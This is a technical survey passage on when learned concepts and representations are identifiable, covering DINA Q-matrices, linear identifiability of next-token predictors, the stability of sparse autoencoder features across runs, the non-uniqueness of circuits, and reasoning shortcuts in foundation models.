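Frequencies can sometimes make up for a missing item. Suppose a test has two single-skill items for each of two skills and nothing else. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, show that this model is identifiable exactly when the skills are statistically dependent:

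$$p_{01}\,p_{10} \neq p_{00}\,p_{11},$$

where *p*₀₁ is the proportion of students with only the second skill, and so on. If the skills are independent, each has only its own two items as views, and the ambiguity from the two-question example returns. If students who can borrow are also more likely to find common denominators, the items for one skill provide a third view of the other. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022) finds the same effect in related models. Being close to independence is also a problem in practice. When Gu and Xu simulated 100 sets of parameters, those closest to independence had the largest estimation errors, even with 100,000 students.

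### When the Q-matrix is unknown

Gu and Xu proved in 2018 that the same three conditions determine the DINA model's Q-matrix along with everything else, up to the order of the skills. Under these conditions, having to learn the Q-matrix adds no shortcuts, whereas learning the rules greatly increased their number in concept bottleneck models.

The reason is that the model can learn only one kind of rule. In the noiseless test with two single-skill items and a joint item, all 24 one-to-one remappings of the profiles would fit if each item could have any rule, but only two fit if each rule has to be an AND of some of the skills, the correct one and the one that swaps the skills. In more flexible models, learning the Q-matrix does add a requirement. According to Gu and Xu, every skill must then appear in at least three items for the model to be identifiable even generically, whereas two items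 can be enough for some skills if the Q-matrix is known.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models*, ask whether a Q-matrix can be identifiable without single-skill items. In one of their non-identifiable examples, there are three skills and three items, and each item needs a different pair of skills. Students with exactly two skills solve one item, students with all three solve every item, and the rest solve none. The same results would arise if each item needed one skill and no student had exactly two. The data can't rule out this explanation because nobody observes which skills each student has.

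For other Q-matrices no such alternative exists, and Lin and Xu derive an exact condition for when this holds. They check it with a satisfiability solver, much as countrss turns the search for shortcuts into a logical formula. Even when the answers determine the Q-matrix, they can't distinguish between profiles that produce the same answers, so only the combined proportion of those profiles can be estimated. An identifiable Q-matrix can also be the wrong one for a test. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) applies the three DINA conditions to 2,000 Q-matrices generated by language models, and treats agreement with a reference Q-matrix separately.

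### Comparing classes of observations

The classes can also be observed. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, assume that each image comes with a class, such as "shark" or "turtle", but that the concepts are hidden, as is the table recording which concepts depend on which classes. The classes act as an auxiliary variable, but the proof relies on the pattern of zeros in the table instead of a particular family of distributions.

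Their main condition, structural diversity, requires that for each concept, some group of classes all lack that concept but together have every other one. Another class must have the concept. Their example table meets this condition.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | yes | no | no | yes |
| Concept B | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Concept C | yes | no | yes | no |

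Class 3 lacks only A, class 1 lacks only B, and class 4 lacks only C. Comparing each of these with a class that has the missing concept isolates that concept. If the model uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true table has, and further technical conditions hold, each learned variable equals one true concept up to an invertible change. Concepts that don't vary with class, such as lighting, can be separated from the others as a group but not from each other. A common alternative needs 2*n* + 1 classes for *n* concepts, which would be seven in this example instead of four.

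If the condition fails for some concepts, comparing two classes still gives a partial guarantee. Suppose sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "ocean" and "shell". The learned variables for "predator" and "sleek body" then don't depend on "ocean" or "shell", but each may mix the two concepts. Adding a class of slow, bulky predators could separate them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing dog breeds can't separate "barks" from "furry" if all the breeds share both. The table of links is recoverable even without structural diversity.

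The theorem doesn't strictly cover yes-or-no concepts. It assumes that concepts are real numbers with smooth, positive densities, and it differentiates them with respect to the class variables.

### From all permutations to reorderings

Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, prove a result for discrete hidden variables without using classes or labels. Each observed variable depends on some of *K* yes-or-no hidden variables, possibly in a highly nonlinear way, and the model has to learn which ones. Their proof eliminates alternatives in stages, and we can count how many remain after each stage.

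| Stage | Remaining transformations | *K* = 2 | *K* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruskal's argument | any permutation of the 2ᴷ combinations | 24 | 40,320 |
| Subset condition | reordering and flipping the variables | 8 | 48 |
| Monotonicity | reordering only | 2 | 6 |

Kruskal's argument requires enough observed variables to form three views. The subset condition requires that no hidden variable's set of affected observations contain another's. To see why, suppose the first hidden bit affects observations *a* and *b*, while the second affects only *b*. We can replace the second bit with the XOR of the two, and *a* still depends on one bit and *b* on both, so the pattern of dependence hasn't changed. If another observation depends on the second bit alone, this replacement fails, because that observation would now depend on both new bits. Monotonicity requires that having all the relevant attributes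 always raise the response, which rules out the flips.

The guarantee is generic, meaning it holds except on a set of zero volume. It is stronger than Zheng and colleagues' guarantee because it leaves no ambiguity about the scaling of the concepts. But the subset condition requires each hidden variable to leave at least one observation unaffected, whereas Zheng and colleagues allow every concept to affect every pixel.

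### What the frequencies add

The last table counts shortcuts under different constraints. It starts from a finite set of maps and removes those that some piece of evidence excludes. Every map in it is a permutation, whereas the training labels of a neuro-symbolic predictor allow merges. A model that must also reproduce the frequencies of the observations can merge only combinations that behave identically. Matching the frequencies therefore restricts merges as a reconstruction objective does, and with enough views it does so without any labels.

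This depends on the observations being independent once the hidden variables are known, which is plausible for well-designed test questions but not for pixels. The slant of a handwritten 7 affects many pixels at once, so they stay correlated even when we know the digit. A latent class model fitted to such pixels might find classes of slant instead of digits. The theory of shortcuts doesn't need this assumption, because its evidence comes from the labels and style can affect the whole image.

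The two kinds of guarantee also cover different things. If a task has no shortcuts and the other conditions hold, a perfectly fitted extractor gets the concepts right on practically every training image. If a DINA model is identifiable, the distribution of students' answers determines the error rates and the proportion of students with each profile, but not the skills of a particular student. Suppose half the students have a skill, and three items test it, each with a slipping rate and a guessing rate of 20 per cent. A student who solves two of the three has an 80 per cent probability of having the skill. Changing that probability would require giving the same student more items, not testing more students.

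## Whether the count applies to representations without named concepts

Most neural networks have no layer whose outputs are labelled as concepts. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations or representations, and researchers search these for concepts after training. Different solutions can fit the same data here too, but they are harder to count.

### What the count needs

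The shortcut count depends on four conditions. The set of candidate maps must be finite, like the 256 maps for two-bit XOR. There must be a reference set of true concepts, so that we can identify the correct map and subtract it from the total. There must be an exact test of whether a map is optimal. There must also be a reason to ignore uncertain extractors. For neuro-symbolic predictors, we can ignore them if extremality holds, because every perfect extractor is then an average of perfect deterministic maps.

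The second condition is strict because the theory assumes that learned and true concepts take the same sets of values. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues say that the case where these sets differ is unexplored. A network with hundreds of activations and an unknown number of concepts is an extreme example.

### Classifiers and next-token predictors

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model computes a representation *f*(*x*) of the text so far, consisting of *d* numbers, and stores another *d* numbers, *g*(*y*), for each token *y*. The probability of a token is

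$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Ordinary image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens.

Suppose two models with the same *d* give the same probabilities for every text. Adding a constant to every score changes no probability, so we compare each token with a fixed reference token *y*₀. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must be the same in both models:

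$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = \tilde f(x)\cdot\big(\tilde g(y)-\tilde g(y_0)\big).$$

Now choose *d* tokens whose differences from *y*₀ are linearly independent in the first model, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix *G*. With $\tilde G$ for the same tokens in the second model,

$$G f(x) = \tilde G \tilde f(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = G^{-1}\tilde G\,\tilde f(x) = M \tilde f(x).$$

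The matrix *M* is the same for every text, so the two representations differ only by a linear map. This map is invertible if the text representations also span all *d* dimensions. The diversity condition requires both the token differences and the text representations to span all *d* dimensions. Roeder and co-authors published this result in 2021, and *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended it to models that don't meet this condition or have different values of *d*.

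For example, the first number in a representation might indicate whether a text is in English and the second whether it is polite. Another model could store the sum and difference of these numbers instead and make identical predictions. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum trained to detect a property, would detect English equally well in both models, even though only the first model has a single number that stands for English.

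*All or None* proves that, under suitable conditions, linear properties of this kind hold in either all models with the same predictions or none. One such property is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". With diversity, these vectors are parallel exactly when the log probability ratios of the two pairs stay proportional across all texts, so the predictions alone are enough to check the property. Angles between vectors that aren't parallel can differ between these models, because *M* can stretch some directions more than others.

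Without diversity, part of the representation may be arbitrary. If *d* is 3 but all the token differences lie in a plane, the component perpendicular to that plane affects no prediction, so it can be any function of the text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a practical consequence for models that feed their representations back into themselves instead of producing a token at each step. Even if such a model predicts tokens perfectly, it can still drift in directions that the output layer ignores.

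The shortcut count can't be applied here because *M* can be any invertible matrix. For a representation of 768 numbers, *M* has 589,824 entries that can vary continuously. The averaging argument also fails, because the identity and its negative are both allowed and their average is the zero matrix, which erases the representation. Nor can optimality be tested exactly on real text. The best log-likelihood in a neuro-symbolic task is zero, but for language it depends on how unpredictable language is, which nobody knows exactly. Marconato and colleagues add that these models give every sequence a positive probability, so they can't exactly match a source that never produces some sequences.

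### When the true factors enter the argument

The linear result compares two models, neither of which has to represent anything real. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, compare a trained classifier with the process that generated its images. They assume that each image comes from a point *z* on a sphere, which encodes its factors, and that the images of class *c* cluster around a vector *v_c*:

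$$p(z \mid c) \propto \exp(\kappa\, v_c \cdot z).$$

A larger κ means tighter clusters. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, v_c \cdot z)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\kappa\, v_{c'} \cdot z)},$$

which has the same form as the classifier. The true process can therefore take the place of the second model in the argument above, and a perfectly trained classifier's representation is a linear function of the true factors. This requires enough classes, spread widely enough, and a different image for every *z*.

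The researchers tested this on synthetic data with 1,000 samples. The last column gives *R*², the percentage of the factors' variation that a linear function of the representation explains.

| Number of factors | Classes | Distribution around each class vector | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.2 |
| 20 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1 |
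| 5 | 10 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 50 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4 |
| 5 | 100 | normal | 99.6 |

The lowest score comes from a setting that meets every assumption about the distribution, while the normal distribution breaks one and hardly lowers the score. This may be because tight clusters leave few training images between the classes. Meeting the theorem's conditions did not ensure good recovery from a finite sample.

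On images of rendered objects, networks trained only to name an object's category also represented other factors. In the Shapes 3D dataset, size predicted from the network's representation had a 0.99 correlation with the true size, compared with 0.21 for size predicted from raw pixels. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a related result for language models. If the text almost determines the concepts, and some other conditions hold, the representation is linearly related to the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text.

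These results supply the missing reference set by assuming a particular generating process. They determine the representation only up to a linear map, so a single number in it can mix several factors. Finding the direction for size therefore requires labelled examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers try to find meaningful directions without labels by training a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations. It rewrites each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

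$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, e_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \text{ with most } z_i = 0.$$

Each direction *e_i* is called a feature, and there are usually many more features than activations. The order of the features doesn't matter. If the activations had one true set of features, two training runs should find the same ones in a different order.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. An autoencoder has one vector for detecting each feature and another for writing it back. They matched features one-to-one across runs, using the detecting and writing vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M,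 shared 42 per cent of them. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

With nine runs on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so an understandable feature may not appear in another run. For example, one detected abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted when the feature was active.

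Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they measured how often a similar one appeared in the other runs, again requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 but comparing only the writing vectors. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5 per cent. The table compares types of autoencoder that enforce sparsity in different ways.

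| Type | Average number of active features | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type reconstructs the activations least accurately. Unstable features matter less to the network's predictions than stable ones, and they often respond to word fragments or punctuation. More training reduced their number at first, but about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

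Geometry can explain such instability. Suppose some of the activations lie in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can express any point in it as a sum with non-negative weights, using at most two directions at a time. They work equally well after any rotation within the plane. Two runs can therefore find the same plane but no features in common, as with the rotated factors of size and brightness.

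Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with synthetic activations that had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. The 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 that lay in a single plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied a similar subspace in every run, but it was far less confined than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60 per cent that of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features. The researchers acknowledge that the synthetic test doesn't prove that all instability in real models arises this way.

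### What theory guarantees for sparse features

If only one feature is active at a time, each activation vector points along that feature's direction, so the directions can be read from the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder can fully recover the features in this limit of extreme sparsity, provided it is large enough and the true features don't overlap positively. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability and recovery for a particular training algorithm, under an explicit statistical model of how features combine. Both guarantees assume that sparse features produced the activations.

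*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof requires four conditions: both runs have the same objective, their training losses converge to that objective, training finds the optimum, and every optimal solution has the same features, up to order. A shortcut count of zero would establish the last condition, so the theorem assumes that the features are identifiable rather than proving it.

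In their experiments, autoencoders that performed similarly could learn different features. They trained autoencoders on up to 50 million tokens of activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstructions were already close to the reference with 5 million tokens. But for one type of autoencoder, the share of features that closely matched the reference was only 2 per cent at 5 million tokens, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million.

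Even these figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the paper's three example matched pairs, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders. With thousands of features, this would be unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

Sparse autoencoders meet none of the four conditions for a count. In real networks there is no reference set of true features and no known minimum loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to a loss function with many local optima. If that is the whole explanation, the features may still be identifiable in principle, because a poor local optimum, unlike a shortcut, doesn't fit perfectly. Comparing runs can't show whether shortcuts or local optima cause the disagreement.

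### Circuits that can be enumerated

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think produces some behaviour. To test one, they typically disable everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. A network has finitely many parts, so in principle we can list every possible circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for small networks that compute logical functions. Their network for XOR had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It therefore had 18 connections and at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sub-networks.

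They followed the two routes that researchers use in larger networks. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and then look for logic gates that its neurons could represent. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To check a match, the researchers use an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input, replace some activations with those from another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

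Neither route led to a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced XOR without error, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. The researchers tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each passed every intervention in several locations.

Here the candidates are finite and the test is exact, so we can count the acceptable explanations. But none of them serves as a reference solution, as the identity map does among remappings, so there is nothing to subtract from the count.

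*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to count by hand. The input *X* is a bit, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is "A or B". A circuit can contain either node, both or neither, and any node left out is set to 0. The table shows whether each circuit matches the full network's output for both values of *X*.

| Nodes in the circuit | Normal operation | After setting A to 0 | After setting B to 0 |
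|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no |
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

Three circuits fit the behavior seen in normal operation. Requiring the smallest circuit leaves two, A alone and B alone. Requiring a circuit to fit under interventions on single nodes as well as in normal operation leaves only one of the three, much as an extra task can remove shortcuts. But that circuit is unique without being a simplification, because it contains every internal node.

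### Circuits in pretrained language models

Pretrained models have far too many sub-networks to enumerate, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that some must produce nearly identical output vectors. The small differences between these vectors don't change the model's answer if it scores clearly higher than the other options.

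*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a small group of neurons, which is feasible because a group of 15, for example, has only 32,768 subsets. Alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer than when it was confident. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that alternatives exist somewhere in the network but not how common they are within a chosen group. The margin argument alone might suggest the opposite pattern, since a larger margin tolerates larger differences.

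Researchers disagree about what it means to find different circuits for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but can replace one another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that circuits from variants of the same task often fail on the other variants, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for different examples. In that case, each circuit may be correct for its own examples. A count of alternatives is therefore meaningful only if every circuit has to explain the same inputs.

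### Matching a network to any algorithm

The second route requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If this map is unrestricted, the test loses its value. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm with the same outputs. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different hidden activations and that the hidden layers can produce every possible output.

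We can see how this works in a network that computes the parity of three bits. Algorithm 1 first computes whether the first two bits differ, then combines the result with the third. Algorithm 2 starts with the last two bits. Suppose the eight inputs produce eight different activation vectors in a hidden layer. To match Algorithm 1, we map the activation for (*b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃) to the triple

$$(b_1 \oplus b_2,\; b_3,\; b_1),$$

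where ⊕ is XOR. If an intervention changes the first entry to *m*, the new triple belongs to the input (*b*₁, *b*₁ ⊕ *m*, *b*₃). Mapping back gives that input's activation, and the network outputs its parity:

$$b_1 \oplus (b_1 \oplus m) \oplus b_3 = m \oplus b_3,$$

just as Algorithm 1 requires. The triple (*b*₂ ⊕ *b*₃, *b*₁, *b*₂) does the same for Algorithm 2. We used only the facts that the network distinguishes the inputs and gives the right answers. The map itself computes the intermediate value, so passing the test reveals nothing about how the network computes parity.

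Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem experimentally with a language task in which a model has to identify the indirect object of a sentence. With flexible non-linear maps, randomly initialised models passed 100 per cent of the interchange interventions for an algorithm that solves the task, although they had learned nothing. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The map's complexity is therefore informative in a way the pass rate isn't, but the researchers know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy.

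Concept bottleneck models have a similar weakness, since an inference layer that can learn any rule can undo any one-to-one scrambling of the concepts.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, but this assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such representations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can stretch activations, but notes that the map between a given network and a given algorithm is still not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that agreement under interventions doesn't establish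 where in the network each variable is represented.

### Whether one explanation is necessary

Having several explanations for the same network may not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people change it. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating sparse features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, there is no single correct set of features, just as there is no single correct coordinate system for a map.

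The view is persuasive when the explanations give the same predictions about the results of anything their users will do. For example, if two circuits predict the same effect for every intervention an engineer might make, the engineer can use either one. Xi and Bloem-Reddy apply the same task-based standard to models.

It is less persuasive when researchers have tested the explanations only in normal operation. In the two-node example, an engineer who has found circuit A expects that disabling A will stop the output from ever being 1. But B still copies the input, so the output doesn't change. A and B fit the observed behaviour equally well but lead to opposite predictions about this intervention.

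*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds such differences in practice. It varies seven choices that researchers make in a circuit analysis, and the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. This matters if a company submits a single circuit to a regulator as the explanation of its model, since other defensible choices would have led to a different one. The finding doesn't refute the pragmatic view, which rejects explanations that predict badly, but it means interchangeability has to be tested each time.

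### What replaces the count

The table compares the settings by the four conditions.

| Setting | Finitely many candidates? | Reference concepts? | Exact test? | Are deterministic solutions enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic task with discrete concepts | yes | yes | yes | yes, with extremality |
| Classifiers and next-token predictors | no | only with an assumed generating process | not for real text | no |
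| Sparse autoencoders | no | only in synthetic data | no | no |
| Circuits in a small network | yes | no | yes | yes, the circuits are deterministic |
| Unrestricted maps to an algorithm | no | yes, the algorithm's variables | yes | yes, the maps are deterministic |

For classifiers and next-token predictors, we can describe the whole class of equivalent models, so it is useful to ask whether a property holds for all of them. The existence of a linear probe for English does, given diversity, but the meaning of a single activation can differ between equivalent models.

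We can also measure the dimension of the indeterminacy set, the set of transformations that leave the observations unchanged. For a representation of 768 numbers, an arbitrary linear map has 589,824 free parameters, a rotation has 294,528, and a separate rescaling of each number has 768. The training setup can restrict the set to rotations, as in one version of Reizinger and colleagues' theorem, where the classifier's weight vectors have a fixed length. But we can't tell from the dimension alone whether the remaining transformations mix the factors.

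Researchers can compare training runs when no theory describes the alternatives. For neuro-symbolic predictors, the overview by Marconato and colleagues suggests training several models to high label accuracy and checking whether their concepts agree. If a task has no shortcuts and the theorem's other conditions hold, the concepts of perfectly fitted models must agree. Agreement does not prove that a task has no shortcuts, however, because training may produce the same shortcut every time. In the parity experiments, for instance, the truth-table models collapsed to two values in every run.

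Agreement also depends on the threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two "shared" features can be as far apart as size is from an equal mixture of size and brightness. Unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a match this close is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the features mean the same thing.

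Comparing the results with those from an untrained network is a useful further check. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable features, although automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. Measuring stability therefore revealed a failure that the explanation scores alone would not have shown.

### Shortcuts in large language and vision-language models

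The overview lists it as an open question whether foundation models, the large pretrained models behind most current AI systems, learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. According to the overview, pre-training should help, because matching enormous numbers of images to captions resembles learning from concept labels and from many tasks at once. But it also cites the labelling errors that Debole and colleagues found in vision-language models as a reason for caution.

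The closest known failure is symbol hallucination, which Stein and co-authors described in 2025. They prompted language models to solve a task by extracting symbols from the input and writing a program that uses them. Some of the symbols didn't correspond to the input, yet the answers were highly accurate. As in a joint reasoning shortcut, the concepts and the rule come from the same model. But nobody has fixed a rule or a list of concepts in advance, so there is no set of maps to count.

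*Chimera* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which vision-language models sometimes answer a complex question about a diagram correctly but fail to recognise simple elements of it. The paper attributes this partly to models recalling facts from pre-training or relying on the wording of the question. These are ordinary shortcuts, because the answer does not depend on the image.

Removing the image can reveal such shortcuts. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) does this for three models on 13 tasks and finds that many of the scores that hold up without the image come from repeating one answer that matches a frequent label. This control wouldn't reveal a reasoning shortcut. A self-driving car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still uses the image to determine when to stop, so removing the image would lower its accuracy, just as it would lower a correct model's.

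The word "shortcut" has another meaning in research on question answering. In the overview's example, a model is asked to name the city in the Orange Free State where the writer of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. It should first identify Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. A model that picks Bloemfontein only because the question mentions the Orange Free State gets the right answer without the intended steps. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this may be related to joint shortcuts in which the concepts are right and the rule is wrong, but nobody has worked out the connection.

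The count does apply to a foundation model that acts as the concept extractor for a fixed program. Suppose a vision-language model detects whether a scene contains a pedestrian or a red light, and a program then applies the driving rule. If developers fine-tune the model using only the correct actions, all 26 shortcuts of that rule again fit the training labels. Pre-training makes most of them unlikely because the model has already learned to associate "pedestrian" with images of pedestrians. But if the model still confuses a pedestrian with a red light, the action labels won't correct the error.
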